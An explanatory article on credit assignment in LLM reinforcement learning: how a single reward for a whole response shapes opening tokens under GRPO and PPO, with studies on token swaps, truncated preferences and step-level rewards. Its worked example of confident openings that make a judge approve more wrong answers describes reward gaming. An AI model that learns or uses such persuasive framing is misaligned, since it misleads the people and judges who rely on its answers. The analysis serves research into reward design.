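# How a reward for the whole response shapes its first words

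## How a reward at the end reaches the first word

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. A sampling step draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete responses, each response receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

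The score is usually a single number for the complete response, called a *sequence-level reward*. The first sentence isn't scored separately, but training still changes its probability in a way that depends on everything that came after it and on who or what did the scoring. An opening phrase could therefore earn reward because it leads to a better answer or because it makes the scorer more lenient. Working out how much each token or step contributed to the reward is called *credit assignment*, and it is hard with only one number per response.

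### Where the number comes from

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which developed around games and robots, onto text. The *policy* is the language model, treated as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Its situation at any moment is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token. Appending a token to a text can have only one result, so all the randomness is in the policy's choices. Within a single response, the same policy writes everything that follows the first word, whereas a chess program has to account for an opponent's reply to its first move.

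In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward approximates people's preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set the pattern for this method with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses written by hired labellers. The labellers then ranked the model's responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which response a labeller would prefer. In the last stage, the reward model scored each new response with a single number, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to raise that score. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the policy learned from the reward model's predictions of what labellers would prefer.

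Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores responses with a program rather than by preference. The program compares a final answer with the known one, or runs the tests for a piece of code. Yang and colleagues credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making this approach popular. They also describe a third source of reward, a language model prompted to act as evaluator. Here, *judge* means a person, reward model or prompted language model that scores the response. An *outcome reward* depends on the end result. It is a *correctness reward* if it depends on a right final answer, and an *approval reward* if it depends on the judge's approval. Some developers instead reward each step of a response, which changes the credit problem considerably.

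### The derivation

Call the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. The probability of the response is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Training tries to raise the average reward, which is the reward $R(y)$ of each possible response weighted by its probability:

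$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

The reward of a given response is a fixed number. Only the probabilities change with $\theta$, so the slope of $J$ is the sum of $R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Since the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the thing divided by the thing itself, $\nabla \pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$. Putting the first equation into this gives the policy gradient:

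$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term in the inner sum is the direction in which to move the parameters to make one token more probable at its position. The reward multiplies the whole sum, so it scales every term, including the first. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so the algorithm samples some and averages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the calculation in three lines of code: add up the log-probabilities of the tokens, multiply by one number per response, and compute the slope.

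This looks unfair to the first word, which takes the blame for a slip 900 tokens later. In any one response it does. Over many responses the picture changes. Gather all the responses that begin with the same token $y_1$ and call their average reward $Q(y_1)$. The average pull on the first token then comes to

$$\sum_{y_1} Q(y_1)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$$

So training reinforces a first word according to how well responses that begin with it turn out when the current policy writes the rest, regardless of why they turn out well.

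### Baselines, advantages and the two common algorithms

If all rewards are positive, training pushes up the probability of every sampled token, and the useful signal is the small difference between pushes. To remove the part they share, the algorithm subtracts a number $b$, called a *baseline*, from the reward before using it to scale each push. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. A good baseline is the *value*, which is the reward expected from a given point in the response onward. The reward minus the value is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a choice did than expected at that point. Training makes choices with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

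GRPO (group relative policy optimization) estimates the baseline by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and averaging their rewards. Suppose six of eight responses are right and earn 1, while the other two earn 0. The mean is 0.75, so each right response has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The original algorithm also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy.

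*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls uniform credit a credit assignment failure, since a successful response reinforces its preamble and filler as strongly as the step that solved the problem. This is true of a single response, but filler that doesn't affect success appears in failures as often as the success rate would predict, so the upward and downward pushes on it cancel over enough samples. The group mean is a valid baseline apart from a constant factor, which arises because the mean includes each response's own reward. Uniform credit therefore makes the updates less precise, but does not by itself push the first word in the wrong direction.

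Some implementation details change how strongly the reward affects each token. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each response before it averages over responses. In the textbook's example, a four-token response and a seven-token response have equal advantages, but each token gets a gradient of 0.25 in the short one and 0.14 in the long one. Standard GRPO therefore reinforces an opening more strongly when it leads to a short correct answer than when it leads to a long one.

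PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older algorithm, tries to credit each token separately. It trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the value at every token. The value starts at the average reward for the prompt and ends at the reward the response actually got, so the changes along the way must add up to the difference between the two. *OPPO* (2026) describes this difference as a budget of credit, from which each token ideally receives the change in value that it caused.

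*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well value models track the chance of success over the course of a response to a maths problem. The researchers cut responses at fixed fractions of their length, had the policy continue from each cut many times, and used the success rate as an estimate of the true value. They then compared the change from one cut to the next with the value model's prediction. The value model got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, which is no better than chance. In one response, the false claim that $x = 0$ was the only solution lowered the estimated success rate by 0.992, while the value model predicted a small rise. Their redesigned value model did better in a controlled comparison, but was still right only 52.7% of the time. PPO is designed to assign credit token by token, but it does not yet do so reliably,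 at least on long reasoning with a reward at the end.

Both algorithms also limit the size of each update with a rule called clipping. They track the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one, and once the ratio has moved past a limit (often 20% up or down) in the rewarded direction, the token gets no further push. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that this restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A rare token that goes from a probability of 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, far past the limit, while a dominant token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of about 0.81 and stays within it. This would mean that an unusual first word needs many updates to become common, while a habitual one can quickly become less likely.

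### A reward for the whole, an update for each token

The derivation assumed that the sampled responses come from exactly the policy being trained, which is rarely true. Training usually reuses each batch of responses for several updates, so the later updates use responses sampled from a slightly older policy. The exact correction multiplies the reward by the ratio of the complete response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. That ratio is a product with one factor per token, so it varies too much to be useful for long responses. Common algorithms correct each token separately instead.

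In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team explain when a token-level objective can replace the sequence-level one. If each token's ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ with $\delta_t$ small, the product of all the ratios is roughly $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$, because the terms that multiply two or more $\delta$s are tiny. The token-level objective is thus a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one that holds while the two policies stay close.

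Qi and colleagues give the exact error. With $r_t$ for the ratio at token $t$, each token contributes the reward times

$$(r_t - 1)\Bigl(1 - \prod_{j>t} r_j\Bigr)$$

The product is empty for the last token, so it equals 1 and there is no error, but for the first token it runs over the entire rest of the response. If 999 later tokens had each become just 0.1% more probable, the product would be about 2.7. The credit for an opening is based on continuations sampled from the old policy, and more text follows the opening than any later token, so more of it can go out of date.

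### Why discounting is normally off

Reinforcement learning often shrinks a reward by a discount factor for every step between the action and the reward. This makes sense in a game that runs for hours. But in a response of 1,000 tokens, a factor of 0.99 per token would give the first token 0.99 to the power 999 of the final reward, or about 0.00004, while the last token would receive all of it. Training would then improve endings and leave openings almost untouched. In the extreme case, a horizon of one token, the trained policy would be identical to the starting model until the last token.

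Developers of language models therefore normally set the factor to 1. The textbook's reason is that the reward scores the completion as a whole, so there is no principled reason to reduce the reward for its early parts. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports training runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different discount factors. With a lower factor on the correctness reward, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that did not seem to lead straight to an answer.

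PPO can reintroduce a kind of discounting through a second setting, $\lambda$, which sets how far an advantage relies on the actual reward and how far on the value model's estimates a few tokens ahead. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, note that a $\lambda$ of 0.95 was a common default. At that setting, a token 100 places from the end receives about 0.6% of the final reward directly. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) warns that for earlier tokens the advantage rests mainly on the value model, whose systematic errors can overwhelm the signal. If a value model overrated text that begins confidently, PPO could train the model to open confidently even though the final rewards never favoured it.

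Yuan and colleagues found an error of this sort in practice, though it depended on a token's position rather than its wording. Their value model started as a copy of a reward model, which gives unfinished text low scores. Its value estimates therefore rose as a response went on, which inflated the advantages of earlier tokens more than those of later ones. The policy drifted toward short responses and got worse at maths. The researchers fixed this by training the value model in advance on responses from a fixed policy, then keeping $\lambda$ at 1 for the value model only. The score on the AIME, a difficult school maths competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

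### A confident opening and a plain one

An invented example shows how this affects a first sentence. A policy opens half its answers confidently ("The answer is clear") and half plainly. With either opening, 60% of the answers are right. The judge approves 90% of right answers. Wrong answers are harder to spot after a confident opening, so the judge approves 50% of those that open confidently and 20% of those that open plainly.

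Expected approval is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 after the confident opening and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 after the plain one. The average is 0.68, so under an approval reward the confident opening has an advantage of +0.06 and the plain one has an advantage of −0.06. Training on approval therefore makes confident openings more common without changing accuracy. Under a correctness reward, the average reward is 0.60 after either opening, so both advantages are zero.

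Training keeps shifting the policy toward the confident opening even after a slight preference has formed. When the policy opens confidently 90% of the time, average approval has risen to 0.728. The confident opening's advantage has shrunk to +0.012 but is still positive, while the plain opening's is −0.108. The plain opening therefore keeps becoming less likely unless something else counteracts the shift, such as the penalty RLHF usually applies for drifting from the starting model.

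Wang and colleagues derive an identity showing that a token raises the odds of success by the same factor by which it is more common in successful responses than in failed ones. At the starting point, 54% of approved responses and 41% of rejected ones open confidently, and the algorithm learns only from this difference.

Suppose the policy has a different opening, "Let me check", which leads it to verify its work and raises accuracy to 70%. A correctness reward favours this opening too, because it earns 0.70 on average, against 0.60 for the plain opening. Whether an approval reward favours it depends on the judge, who may read the phrase neutrally or find it as reassuring as the confident one.

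| Opening | Answers right | Wrong answers approved | Expected correctness reward | Expected approval reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Confident | 60% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| "Let me check", judge neutral | 70% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| "Let me check", judge reassured | 70% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The confident opening gains through the *direct effect on the judge*, who reads the opening and scores the same remaining text differently. With a neutral judge, "Let me check" gains only through the *effect through later tokens*, by changing what the policy writes next. With a reassured judge it gains through both, and how its total gain of 0.16 over the plain opening divides between them depends on which is counted first. If better accuracy is counted first, it adds 0.07 and the judge's leniency adds 0.09. If leniency is counted first, it adds 0.12 and accuracy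 adds 0.04, because accuracy raises the score less when the judge is lenient. A study that reports how much of an opening's benefit came from persuasion alone therefore has to state what it held fixed.

The two effects need different experiments. To measure the direct effect, a researcher swaps the opening, keeps every later token the same, and has the judge score the response again. To measure the effect through later tokens, the researcher forces the opening, samples the rest from the policy, and grades the result with a scorer that ignores the opening, such as an answer checker.

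Chance can also push an opening the wrong way. Suppose the policy samples one plain response and the judge approves it. Its reward is 1 against a baseline of 0.68, so the update makes the plain opening more likely, despite its negative true advantage. If GRPO compared one confident response with one plain one, the plain one would score higher 16% of the time and the confident one 28%. The remaining 56% would be ties, which produce no update. It takes roughly 120 responses of each kind for a gap of 0.12 to reach two standard errors. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained about this problem, likening the method to "sucking supervision through a straw", because a correct final answer raises the probability of every wrong turn on the way to it. Openings also drift by chance under a correctness reward, where the true advantage in the example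 is zero, so a shift in a single training run is weak evidence that the reward favoured it.

### What a reward can favour in an opening

Saying that a policy trained like the one in the example is "optimized to" sound confident describes what training selects. It does not imply that the model intends to win anyone over, or even that it represents the judge. Approval would push the policy in the same direction even if the policy were a single adjustable probability, too simple to have an intention.

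The confident opening is an example of *persuasive framing*, wording that raises approval without improving the content. An approval reward can favour such framing through the direct effect, but a program that checks only the final answer cannot, unless the framing also changes the answer. Neither the framing nor the approval it earns has to come first, because the same reward applies to every token and a reassuring sentence at the end could earn just as much. For approval to produce persuasive openings, judges would have to give more weight to what they read first, or the starting model would already have to put persuasive sentences there. Evidence that training made a model more persuasive therefore doesn't show whether its openings became more persuasive.

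A *commitment device* is early wording, such as a verdict or a plan, that narrows what the model will write afterwards. Its position matters because a sentence can only influence the text that follows it. Correctness rewards and approval rewards can both favour commitment devices. A good plan raises accuracy, so it earns a correctness reward. A verdict in the first line may lower accuracy by ending a search early that would have found the mistake. A correctness reward then works against the verdict, but an approval reward may still favour it if the judge likes a prompt answer.

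A *hedge* is wording that weakens or qualifies a claim, whether or not the doubt is warranted. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes gave long hedging answers to simple questions, though this does not establish that the reward was the cause, or that the hedges came early. Where a program checks only the final answer, a hedge affects the reward only if it leads the model to reconsider its answer. Under an approval reward, whether a hedge raises or lowers the reward depends on the judge and on how often the model is right. For example, an opening hedge might reduce approval of right answers from 90% to 80% but raise approval of wrong ones from 20% to 40%. If the model is right 60% of the time, the hedge raises average approval from 62% to 64%, so training with this judge would encourage hedging. If the model is right 80% of the time, the hedge lowers average approval from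 76% to 72%, so training with the same judge would discourage it.

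## Where in a response preferences and training changes concentrate

The worked example used assumed values for each opening's effect on the reward. With a real model, researchers have to find that effect. Some compare the model before and after training to see at which positions its choices changed. Others examine the preferences that developers use to build a reward, to see how early in a response the better one can be recognised. Both methods point to the start of the response, but the reward is only one of several possible causes of the change there.

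### Comparing two models on the same text

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Haoming Meng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RLVR on maths problems. One version, SimpleRL, was trained with standard GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant that drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model and raises the clipping limit on increases in a token's probability from 20% to 28%. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024. At each position in a response, the researchers gave the base model and the trained model the same preceding text and compared their probabilities for the next token.

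The researchers compared the models using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. To calculate it, they averaged the two models' sets of probabilities, measured how far each set was from that average, and took the mean of the two distances. The divergence is 0 when the models agree exactly and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when no token is possible under both. If the base model gives two words a 50% chance each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.10, which was the researchers' threshold for a large change.

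The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. This is partly because the researchers kept only the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of the probability, which is the set the models sampled from. A word that falls from 95% to 75% counts as unchanged under this measure. But when they repeated the calculation with the full probabilities, the probabilities still barely changed at the great majority of positions.

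Where the change was large, training mostly promoted words that the base model already ranked highly. The trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three in over 80% of these cases under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. An opening that RLVR makes common is therefore likely to be one the base model already used sometimes. But this depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a method, RLRT, that changed far more positions than GRPO did. It also turned words with a base-model probability below 0.1% into the top choice more than ten times as often.

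Meng and colleagues then plotted the average divergence against position, measured as a fraction of the response's length. It was highest near the start, fell through the middle, and rose modestly toward the end. They found the same shape in two smaller Qwen models, in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and on science questions. They link the early peak to choosing an approach and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping.

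Defining the start as a fraction of the response's length is imprecise. Their other results imply responses of roughly 1,000 tokens for SimpleRL and 3,600 for DAPO, so the first 1% is about 10 tokens for SimpleRL and 36 for DAPO. The averages also hide large changes at scattered points throughout individual responses.

### Swapping tokens between the models

To find out whether these few changes matter, the researchers generated responses with the base model but used the trained model's token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold (between 0.03 and 0.1, depending on the run). They also did the reverse, putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses. The table shows how many tokens per response they had to swap on AIME 2024 for one model to roughly match the other's accuracy, not counting swaps where both models produced the same token.

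| Trained model | Direction of swap | Tokens swapped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's choices into base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's choices into trained model's text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's choices into base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's choices into trained model's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

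Some of this was inevitable, because replacing every token on which two models clearly disagree produces text close to the other model's own. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of the experiment in which both models always pick their most likely token. Swapping every disagreement then reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, because the resulting text was the trained model's own. The informative result is that this required swapping only 1.0% to 4.1% of tokens in four pairs of models.

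Control experiments show that both the positions and the particular tokens matter. When Meng and colleagues chose the positions at random, accuracy rose only slowly. When Akgül and colleagues inserted random plausible alternatives instead of the trained model's choices, accuracy was no better than the base model's.

The swaps are limited evidence about the opening. Meng and colleagues also capped the number of swaps and let the original model finish alone. Because the swaps ran from the start of the response onward, a cap of five meant the earliest five. Even the first few changed accuracy measurably, and since a program checked only the final answer, they can only have done so through later tokens. But accuracy kept rising steadily as the cap rose. If the opening had accounted for the whole gain, accuracy would have jumped and then leveled off. The experiment also never compared five early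 swaps with five late ones, and the researchers say that early tokens are not necessarily dominant. They think a small edit anywhere can change the reasoning that follows.

### Early change without a reward

The same team also trained the base model by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text token by token. They used 42,000 examples from a dataset of responses by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This changed many more positions than RLVR did and raised the divergence across the whole response, but the divergence was again higher near the start. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, so we can't conclude from an early peak alone that a reward for the whole response caused it.

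One likely cause is that a base model tends to continue a response the way it began. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) analyzes this effect in refusals of harmful requests. After the first words of a refusal, the base model already gives a high probability to the rest of it, so the later tokens contribute little to the gradient and training mostly changes the first few. The analysis covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Meng and colleagues' measurements would reveal such an effect because both models are given the trained model's text, so by the middle of a response the base model is continuing from an opening it might not have produced.

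Training changes may also concentrate where the model is uncertain, because training can hardly move a token the model is nearly sure of. The update to a sampled token's raw score is proportional to one minus its probability, so a token at 99% gets a fiftieth of the update that a token at 50% gets from the same advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, in maths responses, the 10% of tokens the model was least certain about accounted for 70.3% of the change from reinforcement learning. Models also tend to be uncertain at the start of a response, where many approaches are open, and again near the end.

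Uncertainty cannot explain every change, since DAPO also overturned some of the base model's confident choices. A fairer test of whether position matters would compare equally uncertain tokens at the start and in the middle of a response.

### Extra credit for late tokens

In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 90,000 maths problems with a form of GRPO. In one experiment, they took uncertain tokens from the first fifth and the last fifth of responses and replaced each with the most likely alternative. The model then finished the response 32 times from the original token and 32 times from the replacement. Replacing early tokens changed accuracy considerably, while replacing late ones barely affected it.

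GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit. Another experiment added a bonus for either late or early tokens, so that training reinforced those tokens more after a right answer and suppressed them more after a wrong one. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the late bonus led to higher accuracy than either the early bonus or no bonus.

Both results can be true because replacing a token and raising its credit test different things. Replacing a token shows how much the answer depends on it. Raising its credit makes training adjust that token more strongly but adds no information about whether the token was good, so it amplifies the effects of chance as much as those of a good choice.

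An important choice may also leave little to improve. Suppose one opening leads to a right answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the policy already picks the better one 90% of the time. Forcing the worse opening instead of the better one lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, but perfect training on this choice would raise it by only 2. In the Qwen comparison, equal credit already changed the start of the response more than the middle, so putting extra weight on the start may do little good.

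Response length complicates the comparison, because responses averaged 904 tokens with the early bonus and 1,146 with the late one. Deng and colleagues suggest that training the later parts of a response extends the reasoning, which improves accuracy. If so, the late bonus may have worked by making responses longer, rather than because the model learns more from late tokens.

The advantage of late credit is also small and uneven. In their final method, the researchers used a weaker late bonus for 100 training steps. Average accuracy over four maths benchmarks rose from 44.2% to 45.5%, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 21.3% to 20.0%, a difference of less than half a problem out of 30. The printed constants would make the bonus almost identical at every position, so either the formula contains a sign error or something other than position produced the gain. The team's longer report, *From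 Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), presents the same positional experiments, so it is not a replication.

An improvement from shifting credit between tokens is also weak evidence that the favoured tokens were the important ones, because opposite choices can help about equally. When Meng and colleagues gave more credit to tokens whose probabilities were already changing quickly, average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Favouring the tokens whose probabilities were changing slowly instead raised it to 44.9%.

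### Preferences that survive truncation

All of these RLVR experiments used a correctness reward. With an approval reward, it also matters how early in a response the judge's preference becomes predictable. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They took standard datasets that pair a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, and trained reward models on only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in each response. They then tested these models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

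Three of the datasets (Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow) consist mainly of text written by language models. The strengths of such text might come first just because of how models write, so the researchers added SHP, in which people wrote the responses and supplied the preferences.

| Training data | Complete responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
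| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

The reward models did about as well with half of each response as with all of it, and clearly better on RLHFlow. At 40%, the results were more mixed, with a loss of two points on UltraFeedback. The SHP result suggests that the pattern is not limited to machine-written text.

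The overall scores also hide large changes in opposite directions. On RLHFlow, the improvement at 50% comes almost entirely from the benchmark's reasoning section, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. On Skywork at 40%, the reasoning score rose by about 11 points while the score for ordinary chat fell by about 10. Truncation therefore seems to change what a reward model learns, and it can lower scores in some categories even when the overall score is stable.

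The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained a policy. They used DPO on Skywork pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a baseline model. The length-adjusted win rate was 21.5% for the original Llama model, 24.9% after training on complete responses, and 25.2% after training on only the first half of each response. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, no better than the original model.

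Half a response is much longer than an opening. The experiments came closest to testing an opening in a separate set of tests on UltraFeedback, where the researchers trained reward models for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with complete responses, 79.5% with the first fifth and 70.5% with the first tenth. Guessing would give 50%, so the first tenth gave slightly more than half of the improvement over chance that complete responses gave.

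These results do not show that the first tenth is special, because the researchers always kept the beginning and discarded the end. Without the same test on the last tenth or the second half, it is unclear whether the preference is concentrated at the start or recognisable anywhere in the response. Cutting both responses by the same proportion also leaves the longer one longer, so a reward model that relies on length can still do so.

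### Predicting the reward and earning it

The start of a response can predict the judge's preference even if the judge gives it no weight. Suppose half of all responses come from a careful writer and half from a careless one. The careful writer produces a good start 80% of the time and, independently, a good ending 80% of the time. For the careless writer, both figures are 20%. The judge ignores the start and approves exactly the responses with a good ending. It therefore approves 68% of responses with a good start and 32% of those with a poor one, even though changing only the start would never change its verdict.

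Preference datasets are prone to this problem when they mix responses from different models or people. The start of a response may reveal who wrote it, and the same writer produced the rest. A reward model trained only on starts would learn to recognise good writers, and it would do well on a benchmark even if the openings had not influenced any judge.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) finds that the first halves of two responses often contain enough information to predict which response is better, even though an ordinary reward model's scores for those halves are a poor guide. Nikulkov trained reward models of several sizes on Skywork, the same data that Qi, Qiu and colleagues used. The ordinary models picked the better of two complete responses 84–94% of the time, but only 48–60% of the time when they scored just the first halves. He then trained versions whose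 score at every token had to predict the final score. The largest of these reached 88.9% on first halves and 93.6% on complete responses.

The first half therefore contains most of the information, but an ordinary reward model's score at that point does not reliably reflect it, because training fits only the score at the last token. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model may give partial responses arbitrary scores. This may be why comparisons of partial and final scores disagree so much. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of the first 100 tokens and that of the whole response, though some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which made their two scores identical. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports barely any correlation between the score of the first third and that of the whole response.

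Nikulkov also points out that a good partial score represents the outcome expected after the rest is written, "not intrinsic prefix quality". It is a value in the sense used earlier, so a high value after the opening could come entirely from what usually follows.

Whether this undermines the inference depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, one policy writes all the responses to a prompt and samples their openings at random, so differences in writers' skill can't affect both the opening and the rest. If responses with a certain opening earn more reward on average, the opening caused the difference, though perhaps only through its effect on later tokens.

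DPO on a fixed dataset offers no such protection. It makes the start of a preferred response more likely relative to the start of the rejected one, whether the start was the reason for the preference or just came from the better writer. A DPO-trained model could therefore learn to imitate the openings of good writers without learning to continue them well.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues come closest to testing whether the start of a response earns reward. They compared a DPO-trained model with the supervised model from which it started. The two models' next-token probabilities differed most in the early tokens, but that could simply be because later tokens follow naturally from earlier ones. The researchers then had the DPO-trained model write the start of each response and the supervised model write the rest. At the same divergence from the supervised model, these responses scored higher than responses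 written by a blend of the two models throughout.

This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled where the opening came from. But the reward model scored the complete response, so the opening itself may have raised the score, or it may have led the supervised model to write a better continuation. Swapping only the openings and scoring again would separate the two effects.

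## Maths solutions rewarded by outcome, by step and by token

A single score for a whole response rewards the opening both for its own effect on the judge and for its effect on the text that follows. An obvious remedy is to reward the parts separately. Researchers have tried this mainly on maths problems, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line of working. Rewarding smaller parts can make a model learn much faster, but whether it changes which openings training favours depends on what each reward measures.

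### The answer or the working

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of outcome-based and step-based training. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. For the outcome-based approach, they showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it to imitate the solutions with the right final answer. They then repeated the cycle with the improved model. For the step-based approach, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people.

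They also trained two reward models. The outcome model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. The step model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct, using 1,560 solutions in which human annotators had marked the first major mistake. At test time the language model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. In some runs a reward model also supplied the reward for further training.

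| Training | Who chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward the final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitate human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitate human solutions | Step model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward the final answer | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
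| Reward the outcome model's score | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitate, then reward the outcome model's score | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitate, then reward the step model's score | Step model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding the final answer gave nearly the same accuracy as imitating human solutions, but more of the right answers rested on faulty reasoning. One model correctly answered a question about face masks, but its explanation included the words "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". A reward for the final answer doesn't penalise such a sentence, because the number at the end is right.

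The reasoning figures are rough, because annotators checked 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if it counted only mistakes that both raters saw, and 31.7% if it counted mistakes that either rater saw. Imitation did better than the outcome reward on both counts, but the human solutions it learned from may account for the difference. Rewarding the final answers of a model that had already imitated people raised faulty reasoning only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is well within the noise. The outcome reward didn't teach sound reasoning, but there is little sign that it damaged what the model had already learned.

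The outcome model was also fairly accurate at judging steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. This would explain why training against the outcome model's score produced reasoning with far fewer errors than training against the final answer itself. They warn that the result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

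For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more human feedback, with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems from the MATH dataset. They used these labels to train a reward model, not a policy. In their tests, one fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, a reward model picked one, and a program checked its final answer. With the reward model trained on step labels, the chosen answer was right for 78.2% of problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, that model's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

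These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison that used the same solutions and varied only the labels. Step labels were better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because a model that learns only that a solution failed has to work out where it went wrong. They think the earlier DeepMind study found similar accuracy with both kinds of label because it had few step labels. Their own results measure how well a reward model picks solutions. They graded those choices by final answer alone, so they don't report how often faulty reasoning led to a right answer.

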